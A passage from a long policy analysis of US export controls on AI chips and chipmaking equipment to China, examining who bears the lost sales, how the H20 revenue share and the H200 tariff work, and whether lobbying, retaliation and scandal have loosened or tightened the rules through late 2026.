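| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
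| Taiwan | −38% |

This result fits Applied Materials' complaint that foreign rivals took its Chinese customers, but the method would also attribute to American rules any other rise in Chinese demand specific to chipmaking equipment, such as from Beijing's long-planned expansion of its chip industry. Bonnet and colleagues think the buyers were partly guarding against further restrictions. American equipment makers also have factories in Singapore, so part of the increase there may be their own sales. The effect took about eight months to appear and was larger after the November 2023 rules than after those of October 2022.

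Crosignani and colleagues found that companies in allied countries that supplied blacklisted Chinese firms had 14 to 17 per cent more revenue after the blacklisting than similar companies. The effect was much smaller, and barely distinguishable from zero, when they included suppliers from all countries outside the United States.

Hayakawa and Ito, in *The ripple beyond borders*, studied 17 Japanese companies that supplied parts to Huawei. None of them made the advanced chips that the United States had restricted, but their exports to China fell in 2020 because Huawei could not build as many phones without those chips. The companies with the most research-intensive products took longest to recover, perhaps because they had to adapt specialised parts for other customers. Their total sales held steady or rose, and they sent more goods to their own subsidiaries outside China.

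A foreign firm can gain if it sells a substitute for a restricted American product and lose if it sells a part used alongside one. An estimate that averages the two kinds of firms will understate both the gains and the losses.

### What happened to the Chinese customers

American firms' losses also depend on how well their former customers manage without them. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese companies formed 49 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar companies. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, which suggests that they replaced the American ones. Columbia Business School's *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?* (2026) describes research by Jesse Schreger that similarly found Chinese firms become much more likely to change suppliers after controls.

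A firm that finds a new supplier may not get an equivalent product. Albertson and colleagues, economists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared 149 blacklisted Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. They estimated that a listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. The loss of revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent after five years, though only firms listed before 2020 had five years of data.

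The firms became smaller, but their solvency did not change, so they were no more likely to go bankrupt. This is partly because the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after the listing, which would exclude any company that failed sooner. The 149 firms are also a small part of the 1,227 Chinese entities the researchers found on the Entity List, and firms that publish accounts may differ from those that don't.

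If the estimates are even roughly right, some of the sales that American firms lost did not go to any other supplier. A Chinese company that shrinks by half also buys less from its remaining suppliers, including American firms that sell it unrestricted products.

The losses could last longer if controls push Chinese firms to develop their own technology, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which blacklisted Chinese firms increased their research and patenting. In another study they cite, Chinese firms exposed to a 2007 American rule raised their research spending by about half after it was introduced. But Baek, Hayakawa and Park, in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found no increase in research spending after Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019 among the Korean firms capable of making the restricted materials, even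 though the Korean government was subsidising local production.

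## Who ends up paying

The firm that loses a Chinese order takes the first loss, but others may end up bearing much of it. The firm may reduce the loss by selling the goods to another customer. It will owe less tax on a smaller profit, and it may buy fewer parts or employ fewer people. Economists call the final division of a cost its incidence. With export controls, incidence depends above all on what else the firm could do with the goods.

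### What a blocked order costs the seller

Suppose a Chinese cloud company has ordered 100,000 chips from Marlow, the invented chip designer, at $10,000 each. Each chip costs $4,000 to make. A new rule blocks the order.

If factories can't make enough chips for everyone who wants them, another cloud company, say in Texas, is already waiting to take the Chinese company's place. Marlow then loses only the difference between the two prices, plus the cost of switching customers, such as storing the chips or fitting them to different servers.

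If Marlow can make more chips than it can sell, it can still ship the blocked chips to Texas, but the Texan company then skips the order it would have placed next month. Marlow gains no extra sale and loses the whole margin on the Chinese order. Selling to someone else makes up for a blocked order only if that customer would otherwise have gone without the chips.

One formula covers both situations and the mixtures between them:

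loss = blocked chips × [r × (d + s) + (1 − r) × (p − a)]

- r is the share of the blocked chips that the firm truly resells.
- d is the Chinese price minus the price elsewhere, and s is the cost of switching, both per chip.
- p is the Chinese price.
- a is the cost the firm avoids by not making a chip it can't sell.

In the table, the Texan company pays $9,500 a chip and switching costs $200.

| | Full resale | Half resale | Product made only for China |
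|---|---|---|---|
| Share resold (r) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Loss per resold chip (d + s) | $700 | $700 | None resold |
| Cost avoided per unsold chip (a) | None unsold | $4,000 | $0, already made |
| Loss on resold chips | $70 million | $35 million | $0 |
| Loss on unsold chips | $0 | $300 million | $1,000 million |
| **Total loss** | **$70 million** | **$335 million** | **$1,000 million** |

Each column starts from the same blocked $1 billion order. The loss is largest for the China-only product because Marlow has already paid for the chips. That loss is $600 million of lost margin plus a $400 million charge for the stock. If the rule had arrived before Marlow made the chips or committed to buying them, the loss would have been $600 million.

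The price difference can also be negative, in which case a ban raises profit. Suppose memory limits how many chips Marlow can make. The chip it sells to China uses four stacks of memory and earns a margin of $6,000, while a newer chip that other customers want uses eight stacks and earns $16,000. Every two blocked Chinese sales free enough memory for one newer chip, so Marlow loses $12,000 in margin and gains $16,000, a net gain of $4,000.

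A firm in that position might still want Chinese customers because it hopes to keep them. TBPN Digest's *Trump approves NVIDIA H200 chip sales to China* (2025) notes that the case for selling the H200 assumes Nvidia's software will tie Chinese buyers to its chips. The formula leaves out the value of that tie, which is hard to estimate.

### Which case fitted AI chips

In autumn 2022 Nvidia had few chips to redirect to other buyers, because its Chinese customers mostly switched to the chips it was still permitted to sell them. Redirecting sales mattered more after the October 2023 rules. TSMC could not keep up with demand for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so chips were scarce and other customers bought the ones China no longer could. Nvidia's total revenue rose to a record while its Chinese data-centre sales collapsed, so it found other buyers for nearly all of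 those chips.

Nvidia made the H20 only for China. After the April 2025 licence requirement, it estimated that it had lost $10.5 billion of sales by late July. Its H20 sales outside China over the same period equalled only 6 per cent of that amount.

Nvidia could do little with the capacity behind those lost sales either. The goods and commitments in its $4.5 billion charge would have sold for roughly $15 billion, so Nvidia had apparently already made or ordered everything it needed for those sales. It could reuse only some of the materials. All chip designers write off some stock, but Nvidia's other provisions in that half-year came to only about $1.8 billion.

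For the H20s it would have sold from August 2025 onwards, Nvidia had time to use its suppliers' capacity for other products instead. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), executives said the clouds were "sold out" and the chips already installed, including the H20's Hopper generation, were fully in use. Demand for computing was therefore strong, but customers wanted newer products than Hopper chips, whose sales were only about $2 billion that quarter.

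If those products were short of the same inputs, Nvidia recovered part of the $16 billion of H20 sales it might otherwise have made between August 2025 and January 2026. VectorShift's summary of the call lists memory and contract manufacturing among the constraints, but also power and financing. A cloud company will take a chip that China can't have if it is short of chips, but not if it lacks the electricity to run it.

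Supply again looked like the main limit on Nvidia's sales in 2026. Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February* reports that the finance chief expected supply constraints on advanced chips to continue. By the summer, she still did not expect them to end soon. The H200 is also easier to resell than the H20, because Nvidia designed it for customers everywhere.

How much the November 2026 rule on data centres will cost Nvidia also depends on how many of the blocked chips it can resell. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress said orders waiting for newer chips would protect total revenue. Jefferies appears to have estimated the blocked sales, and Kress the result after resale.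 At a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia would lose $33 billion to $47 billion of gross profit if it resold none of the chips, and $3 billion to $5 billion if it resold nine-tenths at the same price.

Nvidia has also made itself more vulnerable to a fall in demand. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is about thirteen times what it cost to make the products Nvidia sold that quarter. If the AI boom ended while those commitments stood, Nvidia couldn't resell a blocked chip but would still have to pay for it, so losing even an ordinary product would cost as much as losing the H20.

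### Shareholders, the Treasury and employees

Shareholders own the remaining profit, so they bear most of a loss that the firm can't pass on. The 2.5 per cent fall in suppliers' share prices in the New York Fed study measures shareholders' expected loss. Many of them are savers who never chose to own an exporter. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) found that American mutual funds, which pool savers' money, had lower and more volatile returns if they held the affected suppliers.

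Diversification did not fully protect the funds. Their managers sold shares in exporters to China, put more money into fewer companies and bought "lottery-like" shares, which offer a small chance of a large gain. These changes may have caused some of the extra risk. Skill at picking shares or timing the market didn't help, but specialist and high-fee funds did better. Savers in cheaper general funds would then bear more of the loss, unless the higher fees cancelled out the advantage.

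The government shares the loss through corporation tax. Nvidia lost an estimated $9 billion to $11 billion of pre-tax profit on the H20 in the half-year to July 2025, when it paid tax at 14.9 per cent of its income. The loss cut its tax bill by about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, most of which would presumably have gone to the US Treasury. Shareholders bore the remaining $8 billion to $9 billion, less than a third of the $28.1 billion that Nvidia returned to them in buybacks and dividends in the quarter to October 2026.

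Nvidia's staff seem to have borne almost none of the loss. In the quarter to July 2026, the company's research and development spending was 64 per cent higher than a year earlier, partly because it had hired more people and paid them more. Employees who receive part of their pay in shares do lose when the price falls, but Nvidia's gains elsewhere have far outweighed its losses on the H20. The affected suppliers in the New York Fed study, however, did cut jobs. People who lost those jobs, or were never hired, may have lost a larger share of what they had than any Nvidia shareholder did.

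### Suppliers and firms outside the United States

The controls can hurt a small supplier that has no Chinese customers. Suppose a firm sells $50 million of valves a year to an American equipment maker. The valves cost $35 million to make and other costs are $12 million, so the profit is $3 million. If the equipment maker loses Chinese orders and buys a tenth fewer valves, the supplier loses $5 million of revenue and saves $3.5 million of materials and labour, so its profit falls by half to $1.5 million. An estimate based on sales to China would not include this firm.

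The Chinese rush to buy machines probably spared many such suppliers after mid-2023. But makers of specialised parts for telecoms equipment, for example, had no comparable boom, and the New York Fed study found that affected suppliers could also borrow less. Chip firms also have high fixed costs, and CSIS points out that when they sell less, each remaining product has to cover more of those costs. Either the firm accepts a smaller margin or its other customers pay higher prices.

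Contracts shift some of the loss from suppliers to their customers. Part of Nvidia's H20 charge covered goods it had promised to buy but no longer needed, so the companies that made chips and memory for it could expect payment. The contracts protected only orders Nvidia had already placed, and small suppliers may not be able to negotiate such terms.

Judging by the trade figures, foreign equipment makers gained sales in China, but some other foreign firms lost out. Samsung and SK Hynix had permission to bring American machines into their Chinese fabs without individual licences. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS withdrew this permission, effective at the end of 2025. Even if BIS grants every licence they apply for, the two firms have to plan upgrades around its decisions.

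The November 2026 rule moves more of the cost to companies that rent out computing power. Within about three weeks of the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total doesn't measure one year's lost sales, because some of the business was only delayed and cloud contracts often run for several years.

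These operators face the same choice as Marlow. A data centre in Malaysia can serve customers in Europe, so its owner may find new tenants quickly while computing is scarce. Until it finds them, it still has to pay for electricity, staff and any loans to buy the chips. An operator that built near China to serve Chinese companies may have to cut its prices to attract anyone else.

### Chinese buyers and the next customer in the queue

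Export controls leave Chinese companies with slower chips and more expensive computing. If a permitted chip costs 80 per cent as much as the best one but does half the work, for example, each unit of computing costs 60 per cent more, and the buyer needs twice as many chips, plus extra servers, space and cooling. Nobody publishes the prices that Chinese companies pay, so the real extra cost could be larger or smaller. Smuggled chips presumably cost more than permitted ones.

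James reports that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 H200s under American licences but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. They therefore have to pay for data centres abroad, and the chips are less useful for work on data that can't leave China.

Part of the burden on Chinese buyers comes from Beijing. Technopolis News cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. A company that has an American licence for an H200 but can't import it loses out because of China's industrial policy, which benefits Chinese chip designers.

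When supply limits sales, chips that Chinese companies can't buy go to other customers, who gain most of what the Chinese companies lose. If China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 20 to 25 per cent in late 2023, other customers would have received 75 to 80 per cent of the output. They received about 95 per cent, which is roughly a fifth to a quarter more. This estimate is rough because it treats shares of revenue as shares of chips and assumes that the ban did not change total output.

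Most of that gain went to cloud companies and their users in the United States and other countries that could buy freely. In 2026 the amount at stake was much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue.

### Washington's share of licensed sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD also agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China to secure export licences, according to *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). Donald Trump confirmed the deal the next day, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

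The payment's legal basis was weak whether it was treated as a tax or a fee. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and federal law forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or granting export licences. The government could argue that the constitutional ban covers only goods "exported from any State" and that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China never enters a US state. That argument would not apply to the ban on licence fees.

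The later arrangement has a firmer legal form. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of each sale went to the government. Liu and Zhang (2025) reported in *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China* that AMD and Intel would get the same treatment. When the rules came out in January, the 25 per cent had become an import tariff. According to Nvidia's annual report, the licence requires an inspection in the United States before the chips go to the customer, and the tariff applies when they enter the country. The tariff also applies to AMD's MI325X, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA’s Huge China Win, But Tariff Could Ruin It* (2026).

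Both arrangements seem to have raised much less than early sales forecasts implied. The government's receipts in the table are calculated from the companies' reported sales.

| | 15 per cent share, from August 2025 | 25 per cent tariff, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sales | $2–5 billion of H20s in one quarter | $2–5 billion of H200s a quarter |
| Government share of expected sales | $0.3–0.75 billion | $0.5–1.25 billion a quarter |
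| Reported sales | About $60 million (Nvidia, to early 2026) and $390 million (AMD, late 2025) | Up to $3.3 billion (Nvidia, May to October 2026) |
| Government share of reported sales | About $68 million | Up to about $0.8 billion |

The H200 forecast comes from TBPN Digest and may repeat the range Nvidia gave for the H20. The $68 million is based on both companies paying the full 15 per cent, although Washington was slow to publish rules for collecting it. The $0.8 billion could be too high, because a tariff applies to the value declared at the border, and Nvidia may declare less than the Chinese customer pays. Any chips that entered the United States but never reached a Chinese customer would add to that figure.

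Even at the top of that range, the government has raised less from both arrangements than it probably lost in tax on Nvidia's missing H20 profits.

### Whether the seller or the buyer pays the 25 per cent

Dataconomy writes that exporters pay the tariff, and they do hand over the money at the border, but Nvidia can recover it by charging Chinese customers more. How much it recovers depends on whether Nvidia or its customers have better alternatives.

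Nvidia had already written off its H20 stock and could sell very little of it outside China, so keeping 85 per cent of the price was much better than not selling the chips. Nvidia probably bore most of the US government's 15 per cent share on the few it sold.

Nvidia had other customers for the H200, so it had little reason to sell the chip to China unless the price there also covered the tariff. Chinese buyers would then bear the tariff, provided they were willing to pay the higher price. Many could buy local chips instead, and their government was urging them to. When neither side accepts the tariff, the sale doesn't happen and the Treasury collects nothing.

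Kress's remark that the H200s sold to China earned lower margins seems to show that Nvidia paid, but it doesn't. Take a chip that cost $25 to make and sold for $100 before the tariff:

| | No tariff | Seller bears the tariff | Buyer bears the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $100 | $133 |
| Tariff, 25% of price | $0 | $25 | $33 |
| Cost of making the chip | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Profit | $75 | $50 | $75 |
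| Gross margin | 75% | 50% | 56% |

Nvidia counts tariffs as a cost of its products, so its gross margin on the chips falls whether Nvidia or the buyer pays. If the buyer pays, profit on each chip is unchanged but is a smaller share of a higher price. Nvidia's total gross margin doesn't show who paid either, so finding out would require the contract prices. With 2 per cent of revenue coming from licensed Chinese sales, the total margin would fall by about 0.5 percentage points if Nvidia bore the whole tariff and 0.4 if its customers did. It fell by 0.2 points in the quarter to October, which other changes in costs could easily explain.

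### What compliance costs

Firms don't report what they spend on checking customers, testing chips or taking legal advice. Penalties are the main exception. The Congressional Research Service puts Cadence's criminal and civil penalties at about $213 million. The Justice Department's lower figure of more than $140 million is presumably what Cadence owed after the agencies credited part of each penalty against the other. Cadence's shareholders bore that cost, since a firm can hardly charge customers more because it broke the law.

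The cost of routine compliance can only be illustrated. Suppose a compliance officer costs $250,000 a year, including salary, software and office space. Nvidia could employ a hundred for $25 million, well under 0.1 per cent of its annual operating expenses at their October 2026 rate. Employing just one would use 8 per cent of the valve maker's $3 million profit. A small exporter may therefore stop selling to China even where the rules allow it, and that lost business won't appear in any count of licence applications.

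The November 2026 rule extends these checks to data-centre operators, most of which have never had to apply for an American export licence. Firms had until 21 December to complete shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, and operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off the affected customers. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. An operator that follows the warning has to find out who ultimately controls each company renting its machines, even if none of them turns out to be Chinese. It will recover the expense only if its customers accept higher rents.

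## Whether the cost wears the controls down

Firms that lose money to export controls have a reason to fight them, and for a while the controls did weaken as the losses mounted. Between May 2025 and January 2026, Washington dropped one large rule, suspended another and agreed to let Nvidia sell China two chips it had blocked. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again, and by early December Congress was close to writing some of them into law.

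### Three explanations and how to test them

There are three common views of how cost affects the controls, and they lead to different expectations.

| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying: losses make firms lobby, and lobbying loosens the rules | Loosening follows large reported losses, and officials cite those losses | Washington tightens while losses and lobbying are high |
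| Affordability: the controls last because the firms can bear the cost | Washington holds firm while revenue grows and gives way when firms are in trouble | A firm with record revenue wins concessions |
| Substitution: the controls fade because Chinese and foreign suppliers fill the gap | Loosening comes where substitutes are good, and sales don't recover afterwards | Chinese buyers go to great trouble to get American products |

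The claims can overlap, since a firm may lobby because it is losing customers to Huawei. But they differ on whether a forecast of large losses is a reason to expect a rule won't last.

The next table lists the main decisions since April 2025. For each, it shows a cost figure that firms or analysts gave around that time, and Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter the company had reported by then.

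| Decision | Direction | Cost figure | Nvidia's quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: H20 needs a licence | Tighter | Charge of up to $5.5 billion | $39 billion |
| May 2025: BIS drops the diffusion rule | Looser | No agreed figure | $39 billion |
| August 2025: BIS licenses the H20 | Looser | $10.5 billion of lost sales by late July | $44 billion |
| November 2025: Washington suspends the 50 per cent rule | Looser | $200 million a quarter (Lam), $600 million a year (Applied) | $47 billion |
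| December 2025 to January 2026: Washington permits the H200 | Looser | Huang's $50 billion a year | $57 billion |
| November 2026: remote access rule | Tighter | $44–62 billion next year (Jefferies) | $116 billion, reported a day later |

Nvidia's revenue was at a record at the time of all six decisions, so its prosperity can't explain why Washington loosened the rules at some times and tightened them at others. The size of the cost doesn't explain it either, since the smallest figures went with a suspension and the largest with a tightening, though Jefferies made its estimate after the tightening rule came out. Six decisions are also a small sample, and they are not independent, because one president oversaw all of them and several were part of the same negotiation with Beijing.

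### The diffusion rule and the H20

The diffusion rule is the best evidence for the lobbying claim. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association immediately attacked it in public. In May, two days before most of the rule would have applied, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Much like the industry, BIS argued that the rule would stifle innovation and burden companies. It also argued that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. Morrison Foerster notes that American allies had also protested, so industry lobbying may not be the only reason for BIS's decision.

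The rule also posed a new threat to the firms because its worldwide licensing scheme would have restricted sales outside China. Nvidia had recovered from earlier controls by making such sales.

The industry's win was partial. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, and for eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts of it still reflected BIS policy. The rule that removed it also imposed new licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS kept its worldwide claim over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

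A month before dropping the diffusion rule, the same administration had blocked the H20, telling Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia announced how large a charge it expected, and Huang met Trump to argue his case. In July 2025, days after the meeting, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get licences.

That sequence fits the lobbying claim, but Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave other reasons. He wanted Chinese developers to remain dependent on American technology, which is an argument about substitution. He also linked the sales to a trade understanding under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which are used in products including cars and weapons. The licences also gave the government a 15 per cent share, and so a small financial interest in the sales. Because Trump made the decision personally, outsiders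 cannot reliably tell which reason mattered most.

### The 50 per cent rule and the cost of retaliation

The suspension of the rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries suggests that reported losses did not drive the loosening. If they had, this rule should have been among the least likely to be loosened, because Lam expected it to cost only about $200 million in a quarter, roughly 4 per cent of its revenue. Washington suspended it after about six weeks, sooner than any other rule in the table.

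The pressure came from China, which in October 2025 announced sweeping controls on its exports of rare earths, metals whose processing it dominates. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule and China suspended its new controls. A long interruption in rare-earth supplies would have hurt American carmakers and defence firms far more than the subsidiaries rule hurt Lam and Applied.

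In this case, Washington loosened a control because of costs to other industries. None of the methods for estimating lost sales would have counted those costs, because they start from the restricted firm's own accounts. BIS told commenters in 2023 that the risk of Chinese retaliation could not deter it from protecting national security, but two years later retaliation led Washington to suspend a rule.

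### A concession to a firm with record revenue

The H200 decision is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that Washington eases controls only when chip firms are in financial trouble. Nvidia had just reported record quarterly revenue of $57 billion when Trump announced in December 2025 that it could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. By that standard, Nvidia would have had the weakest case for relief in the industry.

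In his announcement, Trump also blamed his predecessor for making American companies spend billions of dollars on weakened chips that nobody wanted, and he promised benefits for workers and taxpayers. He kept Nvidia's newer chips, including the Blackwell generation, out of the deal.

Nvidia's success may even have helped it lobby. A chief executive whose company drives the stock market can get a meeting that the head of a struggling valve maker can't. Firms that can absorb a loss also tend to be able to lobby against it, which makes the affordability claim hard to test on large firms.

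Critics of the decision did not dispute the ban's cost. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the H200 policy would give China more high-end chips and help it build better AI models, and warned that officials would struggle to audit and enforce the licence conditions.

### What Beijing did with the permissions

After Washington allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, Beijing obstructed purchases of both. In September 2025 Chinese regulators also reportedly told large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, which the company had designed to need no export licence.

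Nvidia therefore gained little from the rules it had helped to loosen. By October 2026 the two permissions had brought it at most about $3.4 billion of Chinese sales, less than a third of what it estimated it had lost on the H20 in about three months of 2025. A forecast that assumed lifting a control would restore the lost sales would have been badly wrong.

This seems to support the substitution claim, since sales did not recover and Chinese-made chips took much of the market, but Chinese companies were still trying to get American chips by other routes. The Institute for Security and Technology described cloud-based remote access as a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. In December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's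 Senate testimony* (2026). Companies probably would not rent machines in Malaysia or pay smugglers if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful.

More likely, Beijing is willing to accept worse computing for some of its companies to build up its own chip industry. It has restricted chip purchases itself while objecting to American restrictions, and in July 2026 it denounced new chip measures in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The two positions are compatible if Chinese officials want to decide for themselves which American chips to import, and when.

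Smuggling may also inflate estimates of lost sales. Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip to a server maker or data-centre firm, even if the chip later reaches China. Some of the Chinese sales that appear lost in its accounts may therefore have been recorded under another country. Better enforcement would make the controls more effective but would also cost Nvidia some of this revenue.

### Who lobbies, and for what

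American law requires firms to report each quarter what they spent on lobbying, which subjects they raised and which agencies they approached. The reports don't show how much a firm spent on each subject or which side it took, so readers can't use them to link spending to a rule change. They are an especially poor guide to Nvidia's lobbying, because its most effective lobbyist has been its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump phoned him twice in between, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

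Chip designers mostly want permission to sell. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both firms lobbied the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill. Their trade association had been making a similar case since it commissioned the BCG study, whose forecast of a falling American market share was wrong.

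Equipment makers have a different complaint. Applied Materials blames foreign rivals for its losses and would accept equally strict rules for those rivals instead of looser American ones. Its losses therefore create pressure for wider controls as well as weaker ones. The lobbying claim rests on the assumption that such a firm wants only to be freed from the rule.

Other American companies gain from the controls. Cloud companies get more of the scarce chips, and AI developers face weaker Chinese competition. In April 2025 the AI developer Anthropic publicly urged Washington to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to make chip designers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

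Nvidia opposed that proposal. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out of the final text that December. The H200 rule contains a milder version, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders.

### How the argument changed in November 2026

A year later, the cost argument had become harder to make. Huang's resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang says Nvidia complied with the controls.

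The remote access rule came out five days after he resigned. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, an odd announcement from a bureau that normally writes export controls itself.

A dispute inside the administration probably explains this. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that the investigation had begun in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

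If Trump was right about Lutnick, the truce with Beijing had been slowing enforcement as well as new rules. But it did not stop the remote access rule, which came out on the day Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year.

According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the government has held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing is not an export. BIS therefore controls the chips instead of the service. The Remote Access Security Act would give officials direct authority over the service. The House has passed it, and two Republicans and two Democrats have sponsored a version in the Senate.

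Lobbying may still weaken the details of the rule. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises clients to consider objecting, directly or through trade associations. It highlights the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. A higher threshold would exempt more operators without an obvious reversal of the rule.

### The defence bill

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Two other export-control measures were part of the same push. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass on their own.

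| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to carry, or come with, some means of checking that nobody has diverted them |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers |

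Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that his was the last approval needed. The final text had not come out by the next day, so the provisions could still change.

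Scott's support came on the day Huang testified before his committee. In his opening statement, Scott told Huang, "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising his company's profits by putting national security at risk. In that setting, quoting a large figure for lost sales hurts a firm's case, because the figure shows how much the firm would gain from a looser rule.

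The scandal may have decided the last step, but it can't explain everything. The measures were in the bill four months before Huang resigned, and Nvidia and AMD had lobbied against them before the scandal without getting them removed.

How much the Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia depends on what the company would sell in China without it. Nvidia sells no Blackwell chips to China under the present rules, so the ban would not reduce its current sales. Huang estimates that China would be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia if it could offer competitive products there, and at that rate 18 months of the ban would cost $75 billion. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that the loss would be closer to zero than to $75 billion. The bill would still allow licences for the H200, so its main effect would be to stop a president from loosening the controls further to allow Blackwell sales.

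Industry pressure may also have affected the wording of the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several kinds, including periodic audits. An earlier version had shorter deadlines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that the Semiconductor Industry Association got them extended, but admits that this is a guess. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, and advance notice would leave time to move smuggled chips.

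Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending too much to veto the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent. He expects a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chip sales.

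### Whether the allies match the rules

For equipment, the outcome also depends on other governments, because Dutch and Japanese firms can often take the Chinese orders that American firms can't fill. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how toolmakers in third countries have done so, and recommends that Washington limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join its controls.

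Washington first offered allies incentives to adopt similar controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the December 2024 rules exempted countries that did so, such as Japan and the Netherlands. The MATCH Act would rely more on compulsion. Allied protests helped end the diffusion rule.

American firms would not recover the sales they have already lost if other countries matched the American controls. Suppose the controls stop an American supplier from selling $100 million of etching machines to a Chinese fab, and a Japanese rival takes the order. If Japan then adopts the same rule, the American firm still loses the $100 million sale, but its rival no longer earns money it could spend on better machines.

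If allied countries matched the controls, Chinese fabs would find it harder to replace American machines with allied ones. The controls would slow those fabs more, and executives at Applied Materials would lose one of their best arguments against the controls. But Chinese toolmakers would face no foreign competition for those customers, and China would have more reason to replace allied machines as well as American ones.

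### The case for expecting erosion

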